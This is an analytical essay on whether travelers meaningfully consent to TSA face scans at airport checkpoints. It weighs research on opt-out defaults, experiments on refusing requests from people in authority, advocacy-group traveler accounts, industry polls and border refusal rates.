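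In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), a separate group of critics, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title. Their support for defaults is less independent than it seems, because their evidence was the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, and one of the critics, Goldstein, had run the organ-donation experiment with Johnson.

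Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, objected to using averages at all, corrected or not. The largest effect on food choices in the collection came from a cafeteria study in which customers ate more pasta on days when the staff served bigger portions. The scientist who ran that study told them it had nothing to do with nudging. In their view, averaging such results with the effects of menu layouts and bedtime text messages produces a meaningless number. They think defaults have a real and large effect on organ donation, and suggest that publication bias may even make this effect look smaller than it is, since researchers have little reason to keep testing something they already know.

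In *Rejoinder*, a reply on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues conceded part of this. They would now call their article "No Overall Evidence", and they stress that they did not find that all nudges fail. They still think an average is useful to an official considering nudges in general. They estimate that only about a fifth of the effects in the academic literature exceed 0.3 after correction.

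Researchers still dispute the average effect of nudges. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero averages to an assumption that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Published results contain few negative effects, so under this assumption many more must be missing, and these cancel out the positive ones. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a minority did a lot. Without the bell-curve assumption, the positive results average 0.37 after correction, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This figure leaves out nudges that backfire, so it cannot replace the overall average. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues pooled fourteen meta-analyses in 2025 and found an average of 0.27, which dropped to about zero after a correction for small studies. Nudges that change the structure of a decision again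 had the largest estimate, 0.40, but the difference from other kinds was not statistically reliable.

Correcting for publication bias weakens the evidence for defaults less than the evidence for most nudges. The corrected estimate of 0.12 is not specific to defaults, because it also covers changes to the range of options and to their consequences. Publication bias also seems unlikely to explain a rise from 31 to 86 percent in one firm's pension plan. But the usual estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 are probably too high to predict the effect in a new setting, and no average can replace a test there.

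The effect of a default can vary a lot with the setting. In *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, a review by some of the same critics, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) describe one default experiment that researchers ran on 11 different pools of participants. The default had a significant effect in ten of them, but its size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. They also describe a default that backfired, in which fewer people attended a colonoscopy when a clinic mailed them an appointment than when they had to schedule their own.

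### Time pressure and wording

Defaults seem to matter more when people are rushed, as a traveler at the podium often is. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on decision time, one with a nationally representative sample, and combines their results with those of four pilot studies. Making the desired action the default gave it a clear advantage when people had little time, but the advantage was trivial or disappeared when they had more.

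This may be the most useful result for airports, because they can change how much time travelers have to decide. If it holds at a checkpoint, a traveler who learns about the option when she checks in, or from a sign at the start of the line, should be less influenced by the default than one who learns about it as she hands over her license, even if the wording is identical. Faster lanes would also increase the default's influence, even if declining remained just as easy.

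Wording alone can change what people choose. In a well-known experiment that Johnson and Goldstein recount, patients, graduate students and physicians chose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Half of each group saw the outcomes as survival rates, and the other half saw the same outcomes as death rates. The description affected the choices of all three groups, including the physicians.

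Asking people which option they want to reject can also produce a different answer from asking which they want to choose, even though choosing one of two options means rejecting the other. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) note in *Framing the Default* that earlier research has sometimes found this mismatch. TSA's instruction to tell the officer "if you do not want your photo taken" presents the decision as a rejection. An officer who asked "Camera, or shall I check it myself?" would present the same two options as a choice, and travelers might divide between them in different proportions.

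Telling people that a nudge, such as a default, is meant to influence them does not seem to change how susceptible they are to it, according to research summarized in *Emotion Beyond Bias*. Their susceptibility does depend on whether they already wanted the option in question, which suggests that defaults have less power over people who know what they want. Telling travelers why the camera is the default is different from telling them that they may refuse it. A traveler who did not know she could refuse would learn much more from a sign saying so than one who knew but was going along with the default.

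### From a screen to a security line

This evidence supports the claim that what people choose depends partly on how the choice is presented. It cannot show which of their answers reflects their true preference, and Johnson and Goldstein doubt that a true preference always exists. On their account, many people have no preference about organ donation until somebody asks, and they then construct one from the way the question is presented. If a traveler has never thought about face scans, neither her "yes" in an active-choice lane nor her silence in an opt-out lane may reflect a preference she already had.

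This does not undermine consent altogether, because Faden and Beauchamp's definition does not require a person to have held a view before she arrived. A diner who had no opinion about the fish until the waiter offered it can still choose to order it. An opt-out default is a problem because a traveler can pass through without forming any view. Active choice at least produces an answer, although the wording may have influenced it.

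How well these results apply to airports is uncertain. The question in the organ-donation experiment told participants that they had a choice. They sat at a screen, could take their time and could switch with a click. Travelers may have missed the sign, and they have only seconds to decide and must speak to someone in uniform while a line waits behind them. Those conditions should make people more likely to stay with the default, even apart from the pressure of dealing with a person in authority. But a real camera may provoke stronger feelings than a hypothetical question about donation, and travelers who distrust the government may resist a default it set.

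Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, studied consent requests where people actually encounter them, using the notices that websites display under the European Union's data protection law. A website can show different notices to different visitors and log every click. This is harder at a checkpoint, where people in the same lane see the same sign and overhear one another, and officers may not follow the script. None of these experiments randomized the default at a working checkpoint, so the share of travelers who are photographed only because the camera is the default remains unknown.

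## Experiments on refusing a person in authority

A traveler who declines the camera at a checkpoint has to tell an officer who is waiting for her to look into it, while someone who rejects a default on a screen does not have to face anyone. Psychologists have studied how hard it is to refuse in person by making requests that most people say they would refuse and counting how many actually refuse.

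### The phone-search experiments

American police may search a person without a warrant if she voluntarily consents, and a judge may later have to decide whether she felt free to refuse. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns tested how well an onlooker can judge this. They randomly assigned 203 students at an American university to two groups in a laboratory. Experimenters, who were undergraduates in everyday clothes, asked each of the 103 people in one group to unlock their phone and hand it over, explaining only that they had to take it out of the room to "check for some things." The 100 people in the other group met the same experimenters, read the same request and predicted what they themselves would do.

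Of the 103 people who faced the request, 100 handed over their phones. Only 28 percent of the predictors thought they would do so themselves, and 14 percent thought a reasonable person would. Fifty-six people complied without hesitating, and 28 asked a question first, often a practical one such as whether to take off the passcode. Only two expressed unease or objected. Half of the participants kept passwords or similar information on their phones, and 78 percent used them for banking.

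Everyone also rated how easy, comfortable, awkward, free and pressured it felt, or would feel, to say no. Sommers and Bohns combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning that people felt freer to refuse. The people who faced the request averaged 3.3, and the predictors averaged 4.1. Refusing therefore felt harder than the predictors expected, although a score of 3.3 suggests that people found it difficult rather than impossible.

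Further experiments have also found a gap between prediction and behavior. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) reports three that varied the request and the participants. When experimenters asked to read the search history on people's phones, 92 percent agreed, while 27 percent of predictors said they would. The gap also appeared when experimenters asked to search a bag, and in a more representative sample where predictors could earn money for accuracy.

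Most people also agree to requests from real police. In one six-month period in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search them or their cars, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people a dollar for guessing almost exactly how many drivers had agreed, and the average guess was 10,586, or about 65 percent.

In a much earlier experiment, Howe (1993), in *Voluntary Consent to Police Searches*, used real campus officers, who showed a badge but wore suit jackets or windbreakers instead of uniforms. An officer approached each of 80 male students sitting alone in a room, asked to see his student card or search his bag, and then asked him to stand for a pat-down. Seventy-six agreed to the pat-down, 53 of them without asking why. Afterward, 57 of the 80 said they knew that the law did not require them to agree. Since only four students refused, at least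 53 of those 57 had agreed to the pat-down.

### Why people comply, and why onlookers are surprised

Sommers and Bohns think people comply mainly for social reasons. Refusing a direct request implies that the other person is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, and many people would rather give in than cause that embarrassment. In earlier studies by Bohns and colleagues, participants asked more than 14,000 strangers to do things such as lend a phone or deface a library book. People found it harder to refuse than others expected, even though the person asking had little apparent authority. They complied less often when the request came by email or on a flyer.

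Deference to authority is another possible reason people comply. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks, and most continued to the end. But the experimenter urged participants on when they tried to stop, whereas the students who asked for phones accepted the first no. People may also comply without thinking, because a request that comes with a reason sounds like one they would normally grant. In a study by Ellen Langer, people let a stranger cut in at a photocopier as readily when he said he had "to make copies" as when he said he was in a rush.

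At an airport, embarrassment should matter less if travelers can decline without speaking to anyone. Deference would remain wherever the request clearly came from TSA, and travelers who comply automatically need something to interrupt the routine.

Onlookers miss the pressure because they are calm when they imagine the scene. Sommers and Bohns compare this to research in which people said they would be willing to dance in front of an audience, but were less willing when the time came. People who had just watched a frightening film made better predictions, presumably because they were already anxious. An official who designs a checkpoint, or a judge who reviews one, is also calm, so telling an officer "no photo" looks easy to them because it takes only a second.

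High compliance does not prove that people acted against their wishes. Perhaps the predictors misjudged themselves, and the people who handed over their phones didn't much mind, since they could reasonably trust a university not to harm them. Sommers and Bohns concede that they cannot tell from their design which group showed its true preferences, but they think pressure better explains the compliance. In their second experiment, 17 people who had surrendered their phones said a reasonable person would have refused, while only five who had refused said a reasonable person would have complied.

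### What happens when people know they may refuse

That second experiment tested the obvious remedy of telling people they can refuse. The experimenter told half of the participants that they had this right and that using it would not affect their participation or payment. Asked later whether they could have refused without penalty, 81 percent of those who got the notice said yes, compared with 30 percent of those who did not.

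Their behavior changed much less. Among the people who faced the request, 90 percent of those who didn't get the notice handed over their phones, compared with 83 percent of those who got it. The notice also didn't make them feel significantly freer.

Sommers and Bohns conclude that such warnings fail because people comply for social reasons, not for lack of information. Their result is too weak to establish this. Only 105 people faced the request, and a standard calculation puts the effect of the notice between a 20-percentage-point drop in compliance and a 5-point rise. Five people refused without the notice, and nine refused with it. The notice may well have helped some people refuse, but it clearly did not get most of them to refuse, which is what the predictors said they would do.

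In two later experiments, reported in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) tried to make refusing easier by giving people words to use. They made the same phone request and told everyone that refusing carried no penalty. They told one group that they could refuse and told the other group what to say, such as "I'd rather not." In both experiments, the people given the words felt freer to say no, by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale.

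| Share who handed over an unlocked phone | No notice | Told they may refuse | Given words to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommers and Bohns, first experiment | 97% | – | – |
| Sommers and Bohns, second experiment | 90% | 83% | – |
| Schlund and colleagues, first experiment | – | 80% | 70% |
| Schlund and colleagues, second experiment | – | 83% | 78% |

None of the differences within a row is statistically significant, but they are all in the same direction. When Schlund and colleagues pooled their two experiments, the result fell just short of significance. The most reasonable reading is that a notice reduces compliance a little, a ready-made phrase may reduce it a little more, and at least two-thirds of people still comply.

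### Ohio drivers

Evidence from traffic stops is consistent with this but harder to interpret. In 1995, Ohio's supreme court ruled that police must tell a stopped driver that she is free to go before asking to search her car. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that rule in *Ohio v. Robinette* (1996), holding that the federal Constitution does not require such a warning. In *Voluntary Consent or Obedience to Authority*, Lichtenberg (1999) examined Ohio Highway Patrol searches from 1987 to 1991 and from 1995 to 1997. Sommers and Bohns report that he found drivers consented no less often after the warning was introduced.

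Lichtenberg could not separate the effect of the warning from the effects of other changes in Ohio over those years. The comparison is also limited because the warning told drivers that they could leave, which is not quite the same as telling them that they could refuse a search.

Lichtenberg's interviews suggest another reason why the notice made no difference. Many drivers did not believe it and assumed that the police would search the car even if they refused. Some who refused were searched anyway. Lichtenberg reached only 54 of the 799 drivers he looked for, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common this was. In the laboratory, by contrast, most of the students who heard the notice believed it. An airport sign has to be credible as well as visible, and it will quickly lose credibility if officers argue with people who rely on it.

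After a court ruling in 1975, New Jersey's state police began telling drivers they had a right to refuse searches and using written consent forms. Almost three decades later, 95 percent of drivers still agreed to be searched.

### When "you are free to refuse" produces more agreement

Salespeople and charities have a reason to mention the right to refuse, since doing so may make people more likely to agree. In a persuasion method called "but you are free," someone asks for something, such as change for the bus, and adds that the other person is free to accept or refuse. PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* reports that Christopher Carpenter's 2013 analysis of 42 studies, with more than 22,000 participants, found that the added words doubled the chance of a yes.

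That figure probably overstates the effect. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) analyzed 52 experiments and again found a medium-sized average effect, 0.44 standard deviations. But they rated only seven studies as having a low risk of bias, and the average in those was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. They also estimated that experiments of this kind should reach a significant result only about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than by chance alone.

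Even if the method works, it does not contradict the phone experiments. Most strangers presumably keep their change unless something persuades them, so agreement can rise a lot, but it cannot double when 90 percent of people already comply. One result of the phone experiments does fit the persuasion research. Among the predictors, who only imagined the request, the notice raised the share who said they would comply from 12 to 30 percent, although this was not quite significant. Sommers and Bohns suggest that the friendly statement of rights made the request seem more acceptable.

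An agency therefore cannot judge a notice by the number of refusals alone. Suppose an airport starts telling every traveler about the manual check and the number of refusals stays the same. Perhaps the travelers were willing all along, or they still feel unable to refuse, or the notice's courtesy persuaded some people to agree while its information led as many others to refuse. Only the second explanation is a problem for consent, and to identify it, the airport would have to ask travelers how free they felt to refuse. A notice can tell people about an alternative without reducing the pressure to agree. It can also leave them worse off, because courts tend to treat a warning as strong evidence that consent was voluntary, whether or not it made refusing easier.

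### How much of this applies at the checkpoint

Several features of a checkpoint should make refusing harder than it was in the laboratory. The officer wears a uniform, and research cited by Sommers and Bohns found that people obey someone in uniform more readily than someone in street clothes. Other passengers are waiting behind the traveler and can hear what she says. She has a flight to catch, and the officer belongs to an agency that can order more screening. TSA promises that declining won't lead to more screening, but she may not know or believe this, and she may worry that refusing looks suspicious. The students only had to worry about a five-dollar payment and an awkward moment. To comply, they also had to unlock a phone and hand it over, while a traveler in an opt-out lane only has to keep following instructions.

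Other features of the screening should make refusing easier. The request is routine, and TSA publishes the right to decline, so a traveler can decide at home and plan what to say. Declining also implies little about the officer, who did not invent the scan and has a standard procedure for people who don't want it. An experimenter who asks for a stranger's unlocked phone has no comparable procedure. Most important, Sommers and Bohns chose a request that people would dislike, whereas many travelers do not mind the camera and so have no objection for pressure to override.

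The phone experiment allows a rough estimate of how pressure could affect travelers who know they can refuse. Among people who received the notice, 70 percent of those asked to predict their response said they would refuse, but only 17 percent of those who faced the request did. If the predictions reflect what people wanted, about one in four of those who wanted to refuse did so. At the same rate, if 20 of every 100 travelers preferred the manual check and all 20 knew about it, five would ask for it and 15 would be photographed. Nobody has run this experiment at a checkpoint, so the rate there could be higher or lower.

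Whether those 15 have consented depends on how much pressure is compatible with consent. Simmons would say they have if they kept quiet only out of embarrassment. The manual check is also an acceptable alternative in Olsaretti's sense, even if it is awkward to request. The case that they did not consent is stronger for any who expect a penalty. Even on Simmons's view, the silence of the 15 would not show that they were happy to be photographed.

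If people comply mainly to avoid offending someone, an automatic gate should be easier to refuse than an officer, and the lower compliance with emails and flyers supports this. But in *Forms of Commitment* (Sommers and Bohns, 2026), people who received the phone request in writing felt more pressured than people who heard it aloud. Sommers and Bohns attribute this to the resemblance between consent forms and contracts. Unlike a flyer, which people can throw away, a form seems to call for a signature. A gate that showed "camera" and "officer" as two equal buttons might avoid both the fear of offending someone and the resemblance to a contract. A gate that showed a page of terms above an "I agree" button could easily feel like a contract to be signed while other people wait in line.

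## What travelers report about opting out

Nobody has repeated the phone-search experiments at an airport checkpoint, but the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a research and advocacy group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, has collected accounts from travelers who encountered the TSA camera. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) concludes from 420 of these accounts that many travelers experience the scan as mandatory, even though TSA presents it as voluntary. In polls paid for by the travel industry, about four in five Americans support biometric checks at TSA checkpoints. Both results can be right, because AJL and the pollsters asked different people different questions.

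### Who filled in the scorecards

AJL gathered the accounts with an online questionnaire called the TSA Scorecard, which it promoted on its website, on social media and in newsletters as part of a campaign that also told people they could refuse the scan. By June 2, 2025, it had received 864 responses, the earliest from 2023. Buolamwini and her co-authors left out accounts of border checks and boarding gates. They based their main results on the 420 responses about trips on or after March 1, 2024, when TSA began to consider the program fully operational. They kept 310 responses about earlier trips for comparison.

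The 420 responses are spread unevenly across 91 airports. Boston, where AJL is based, accounts for 49 responses, while 32 airports account for one each. Only 29 percent of Boston respondents saw a sign about opting out, compared with 47 percent of everyone else, so the mix of airports affects the overall results.

The respondents also chose to take part, so their answers cannot be generalized to all travelers. This probably skews the answers to different questions in different directions. People who follow a campaign about face scans are more likely than most to know that they can refuse, though some respondents may have learned this only after their trip and filled in a scorecard for that reason. Travelers who met a rude officer have more reason to fill in a scorecard than those who met a polite one, so the accounts of treatment are probably too negative. AJL also has its own position, which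 is that TSA should stop using face recognition at checkpoints.

The scorecards are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong at a checkpoint than of how often it does. If a traveler reports that an officer called the scan mandatory, and she remembers correctly, it happened at least once.

### What travelers saw and heard

Of the 420 respondents, 233 (55.5 percent) said they saw no sign about the right to opt out. Travelers who don't see a sign usually can't tell whether there was one, but a few respondents asked officers to help them look and still found nothing. Among the 125 people who wrote about signs in their own words, 47 called them missing and 24 called them clear. Another 42 had seen a sign but doubted that other travelers would. One traveler who passed through San Francisco in July 2024 described dozens of screens around the line, none of which mentioned opting out. That information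 was on a letter-size sheet of paper that could be read only from directly in front of the scanner.

Of the 187 people who saw a sign, 90 still said they had not received clear information about the program. Overall, 311 people, or 74 percent, said this. One traveler at New York's Kennedy airport followed the links on a sign and ended up in "a sea of links and PDFs." Buolamwini and colleagues tried a similar search and reached a government page that listed 48 privacy assessments, with the one on face matching listed 40th.

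Only four respondents, about 1 percent, said an officer had told them aloud about the right to refuse. The report says officers asked these four for consent, but the questionnaire covered only whether anyone had "verbally informed" them of the right, which an officer can do without waiting for an answer. One of the four said no, but reported that the officer then photographed their child. The low number probably reflects TSA's procedure more than careless officers, because the agency relies mainly on signs.

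Respondents who traveled after March 1, 2024 reported seeing a sign and receiving clear information more often than the 310 earlier respondents did. They reported slightly less often that an officer told them aloud about the option. TSA may well have improved its signs during the trial period, but the two groups were different people at different airports, and the campaign may have taught later respondents where to look.

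### Why some people never asked

The 420 travelers who answered the questionnaire reported whether they had asked to opt out and, if so, whether it worked. Their answers were as follows.

| What the traveler reported | People | Share of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to opt out and succeeded | 195 | 46% |
| Asked, but the camera scanned them anyway | 29 | 7% |
| Asked, but could not tell whether it worked | 13 | 3% |
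| Did not know that opting out was possible | 83 | 20% |
| Had no chance to ask before the scan | 48 | 11% |
| Felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences | 35 | 8% |
| Did not ask, with no reason given | 8 | 2% |
| Gave another answer or none | 9 | 2% |

The scorecard does not reliably show that hardly anyone accepts the scan willingly, even though only eight of the 174 people who did not ask chose a plain "No" over the three explanations in the table. Those are the only explanations for not asking printed in the report's appendix, and none lets a traveler say that she knew about the option and did not mind the camera. She would have had to choose "No" and, if she wanted to, explain herself in the comments. Someone who did not mind the scan also had little reason to fill in the scorecard at all.

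The answer choices also overlap. A traveler who learned about the option just after the camera photographed her could truthfully say either that she did not know or that she had no chance to ask. AJL's staff read the written comments alongside the fixed answers and found more people in each group. They counted 95 people who had been unaware of the option and 82 who had reached the camera before they could refuse, including some who then asked anyway. Another 49 mentioned fear or discomfort.

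The answer choice that combines feeling uncomfortable with fearing consequences is the least helpful for judging consent. Only fear of a penalty gives a strong reason to doubt consent, and the totals do not show how many of the 35 people who picked this answer feared one.

Thirty commenters mentioned the length of the line or the risk of missing a flight, and some of them would have preferred to opt out. One traveler wrote that everyone else was quietly accepting the scan, so "deviating from that norm felt uncomfortable." Sommers and Bohns think this social pressure explains compliance in their experiments, but the traveler also blamed vague signs.

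Another question may have influenced how people remembered their trip. AJL's published questionnaire asks "Do you want your airport face data held by the government?" before the question about opting out. The wording implies that the government keeps the data, but in routine operation the device deletes the photo after the comparison. Respondents who had just answered no may have been more likely to say they never wanted their own scan.

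Twenty-nine people wrote that an officer had told them it was too late to opt out. This complaint is easier to believe, because inserting the license already switches on the camera. These travelers evidently had not known when their chance to object would end.

### Two refusals in Las Vegas

Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 82 percent succeeded. This is fairly good evidence in TSA's favor, since people who failed had an obvious reason to report it. Officers seem to honor most requests from travelers who know what to ask for. It is harder to say how they respond to less determined travelers, because someone who gives up at the first objection may not be counted as having asked.

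Two March 2025 accounts from the Las Vegas airport show how much can depend on the officer. In one, a traveler had learned from AJL that the scan was optional but was nervous about declining. When the officer asked the traveler to stand in front of the camera, the traveler said the photo was optional and asked to opt out. The officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me," then compared the license with the traveler's face and let them through.

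The other traveler had declined the photo on earlier trips and asked to do so again. This officer closed her lane with a rope, took the traveler's documents to another lane and stayed away for five minutes. She then came back and examined the documents for another five minutes. When the traveler asked whether there was a problem, she said she had to verify everything manually and added, "you should consider just allowing the photo next time." The traveler found the episode "deliberate and intimidating."

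AJL would count both refusals as successes, since neither traveler describes being photographed. But TSA promises that declining will not take longer, and declining took the second traveler ten minutes. A person with a tight connection might not risk that delay again.

Other travelers also had trouble when they refused. Officers pressured or discouraged 56 of the 420 respondents, according to their comments. Twenty-seven described officers setting them aside for extra manual screening, which in one case contributed to a missed flight. In San Francisco, an officer sighed at a traveler who declined and sent the traveler to a colleague. Neither officer had the tool they said they needed, and fetching it took about ten minutes. An airport can prevent that kind of delay by keeping the equipment for a manual check in every lane.

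False statements are more serious than delays. Twenty-three people said officers had given them wrong information, for example that the scan was mandatory or soon would be, that refusing would put them on a list, or that someone would call the police. An officer told one traveler who tried to decline that the scan had been mandatory "since January 1st." The traveler answered "I do not consent," was told the same thing again, and was scanned without consent. Even if the traveler had agreed, the false statement would have undermined that consent, because it denied that there was an alternative.

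Of the 192 people whose written accounts described how officers treated them, 130 reported bad treatment and 64 reported respectful treatment; two reported both. A traveler in Boston asked, "Can I opt out?" while handing over the license. The officer answered, "That's the way to do it," and explained that some people walk up and shout "no" at him. The traveler had attended an AJL webinar and would have felt uncomfortable asking without it. The Las Vegas traveler who refused easily had also prepared. We can't tell from these anecdotes whether preparation made refusing easier, but they resemble the experiments by Schlund and colleagues, in which people felt freer to refuse when they had been given words to use.

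### Percentages that lost their base

Several of AJL's figures changed meaning as other people repeated them. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) reports that 74 percent of respondents were unaware that they could opt out. AJL's 74 percent is the share who said they had not received clear information about the program. At least 237 of the 420 respondents knew they could opt out, because they asked to, so at most 44 percent can have been unaware. The comments and fixed answers together indicate that about 23 percent were.

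AJL contributed to the confusion by writing in its report's summary that nearly three out of four respondents did not receive "a notice" about the scans. The question was whether they had received clear information, and a person can read a notice and find it unclear.

The share of travelers who reported bad treatment is also easy to misread. A University of Oxford press release, *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), presents 67 percent as a share of the travelers who decided to opt out, but it is a share of the 192 people who chose to write about their treatment. Travelers whose officers simply accepted the request probably had little reason to write. The 130 people who reported bad treatment are 31 percent of the full sample. Even if all of them had asked to opt out, they would make up 55 percent of the 237 who did.

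Fight for the Future announced in *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025) that 80 percent of those AJL surveyed were concerned about the collection of face data. That is 293 of the 365 people who wrote down a concern, or 70 percent of all 420 respondents. The correction matters less here because a large majority of respondents were worried about the program either way, as would be expected given how AJL recruited them.

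### Why TSA received so few complaints

TSA's own records show much less dissatisfaction. The agency identified 97 complaints about face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. It receives about 2,000 reports from travelers every day, so roughly one in 6,000 during that period was a complaint about face recognition.

This is weak evidence that the option was working. TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition, so a traveler had to bring up the subject herself. PCLOB's staff thought travelers lacked a suitable way to report their concerns. The cameras were also much rarer then, at only 16 airports when a group of senators wrote to TSA about them in February 2023.

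Even with a better form, a complaint system would miss some of the most important cases. Travelers who never learned they could refuse do not know they have anything to complain about. Those who kept quiet out of embarrassment may blame themselves. Those who argued with an officer still have to find the right web page after reaching their gate, for no obvious benefit.

Buolamwini and colleagues cite the more than 800 scorecards as proof that the 97 complaints understate the problem. The complaints probably do understate it, but the scorecards can't be used to measure by how much. AJL collected them over a longer period, asked people to send them in, and received many from travelers whose refusals had worked. The 310 responses about trips before March 2024 are a fairer comparison, though not all of those are complaints either.

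### What the travel industry's polls asked

The U.S. Travel Association, a trade group, has commissioned polls on airport security from the research company Ipsos. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses and supplies a tablet and an internet connection to people who have none, so its results can represent American adults in a way that AJL's cannot. The association announced the 2024 results in *4 out of 5 American Travelers Embrace Biometrics Use at Airport Security* (2024).

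The latest poll, Ipsos' *U.S. Travel Association Biometrics Survey* (2025), surveyed 1,168 adults in October. It found 81 percent in favor of biometrics at TSA checkpoints and 16 percent against, with a margin of error of about three points. About half of the supporters were "somewhat" rather than "strongly" in favor. Only 3 percent of adults chose privacy as their biggest concern, other than the ticket price, about flying.

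The wording made it easy to support biometrics. Ipsos asked about using them "to confirm the identity of flyers and ensure aviation safety and security", which assumes that they make flying safer. The question came late in a long survey, after respondents had considered whether the United States was falling behind in security technology and whether machines check identities more accurately than people do.

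"Biometrics" is also a vague word. In the same poll, 88 percent of adults said a fingerprint is a biometric, but only 71 percent said a photo of the face is, so some supporters may have had fingerprint readers in mind. When TSA (2024) announced an award for its checkpoint cameras, it cited the 2024 poll as showing that 80 percent of air travelers support "facial recognition technology", a more specific claim than the poll question justified.

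In these polls, "air travelers" are people who have ever flown. In 2025, 24 percent of them had last flown more than five years earlier, and another 11 percent between three and five years earlier. TSA began placing the cameras at checkpoints in 2023, so about a third of these travelers had almost certainly never encountered one in routine use.

One Ipsos question did describe the actual procedure. It asked how concerned people were about "voluntarily" having TSA compare their face with their driver's license, and 26 percent were concerned, down from 42 percent in 2024. WTOP's *Americans warm up to tech that scans faces at airport security* called this a change in attitude but understated the decline as 16 percent. The share fell by 16 percentage points, or well over a third.

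It is less clear whether attitudes to face scans really changed. Between the same two polls, concern about burglary fell by 17 points and concern about identity theft fell by 14. Americans may have been less worried in general in 2025, or the questionnaire may have changed in a way that lowered every measure of concern. Either explanation would account for most of the drop in concern about face scans, even if people liked the scans no more than before.

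Support also came with conditions. In 2025, 77 percent of respondents agreed that capturing biometrics is acceptable as long as the government deletes the pictures after use, but 61 percent considered biometrics a data security risk. If a government agency managed the data, 28 percent told Ipsos they would be less likely to support biometrics at checkpoints, and 17 percent said more likely. TSA is a government agency, so some support may weaken when people think about who operates the camera.

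Airlines report similar enthusiasm in other countries. Their international trade association, IATA (2025), concluded from its global passenger survey that biometric use at airports is growing. This growth is weak evidence of consent where the systems are opt-out.

### How both can be true

How well an opt-out works matters mainly to people who want to use it. Suppose 1,000 travelers hold the views that Ipsos found, and all 160 who oppose biometrics would rather show their license to an officer. If only a quarter of them manage to ask, as the phone-search experiments might suggest, 40 will ask and 120 will let the camera photograph them. If refusals then fail as often as they did for AJL's respondents, about five of the 40 will be photographed anyway. The roughly 810 travelers who support the scan will notice nothing wrong, and a poll taken at the exit would still show 81 percent approval.

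The rates in this example are borrowed from other settings and may be wrong for ordinary travelers. But the example shows why high approval in polls doesn't contradict AJL's complaints. A person can like the technology without knowing it is optional. She can also approve of it because she believes anyone who objects can easily decline, in which case the second Las Vegas traveler's experience should trouble her too.

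Ipsos did not ask whether people knew they could refuse, whether they had ever tried, or which kind of check they would choose. AJL asked about knowledge and refusal, but its respondents found the survey through a campaign on the subject. Someone would have to question a random sample of travelers just past the checkpoint to find out how many accept the camera only because they think they must.

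## How many people refuse when refusal is recorded

TSA has counted refusals of face scans at least once, in a 2019 test cited in PCLOB's 2025 report. Signs and staff told travelers that they could decline, and only 0.18 percent of about 13,000 people did, or roughly one in 550. The count does not identify people who would have preferred the manual check but did not ask for it, so it may understate how many minded the camera.

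### Where the 0.18 percent comes from

PCLOB credits the figure to TSA but takes it from a rule that CBP proposed in November 2020. In that proposal, DHS said that TSA had been testing face matching at some locations and had counted refusals over two days in the summer of 2019. Signs said the scan was optional, and the TSA agent asked travelers whether they wanted to opt out. The final rule adds that all the travelers were at a single airport.

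The 0.18 percent rate amounts to about 23 of the 13,000 travelers. Chance alone could easily have produced a rate from 0.11 to 0.27 percent, and two summer days at one airport may not represent other places or seasons.

The test also differed from today's standard checkpoint. The software compared each traveler with a gallery of photographs from CBP, whereas a CAT-2 compares travelers with the photos on their own licenses. More important for consent, the agent asked travelers for permission, while TSA relies mainly on signs at the CAT-2. The 0.18 percent refusal rate therefore comes from a more careful procedure than most travelers now encounter.

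CBP used TSA's checkpoint refusal rate to estimate how much time cameras would save at the boarding gates of international flights, because it had to subtract the US citizens who would decline. It applied the rate to a projected 63 million citizens in 2024, which implied about 113,000 refusals. A rough number was good enough for this estimate, since doubling the refusal rate would have changed the number of people photographed by less than 0.2%.

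In the final rule, DHS calls 0.18 percent the rate at which US citizens opted out of the biometric exit program, but in the proposal it described the figure slightly differently, as coming from a count of travelers in general during a TSA test.

### Later counts at the border

Several commenters on the proposal thought the rate was too low. The Identity Project's *Comments on NPRM, Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens* (2020) objected that CBP had not considered how many more people would opt out under different conditions. Biometric Update's *Civil rights groups say CBP ignored them* had suggested that few people opted out of CBP's own program because few knew they could.

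CBP measured again, and the final rule gives three new rates.

| Where | Whose refusals | Refusal rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA checkpoint test, 2019 | All travelers | 0.18% | Two-day count at one airport |
| Boarding gates, 2021 | All outbound travelers | 0.28% | CBP study, August 22 to September 1 |
| Arrival by air | US citizens | 0.13% | CBP databases |
| Arrival on foot at a land border | US citizens | 0.21% | CBP databases |

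The critics were right that 0.18 percent was too low for boarding gates, since the new estimate is more than 50 percent higher. But even by that estimate, fewer than three travelers in 1,000 declined.

The rate for citizens alone may have been higher. CBP calculated the 0.28 percent from all outbound travelers and then applied it to citizens. Foreigners could also decline at the gate then, although they may have been more reluctant to draw attention to themselves. CBP had earlier projected that citizens would make up about 44 percent of outbound passengers in 2021. If they did, and every refusal came from a citizen, the citizens' rate would have been about 0.64 percent.

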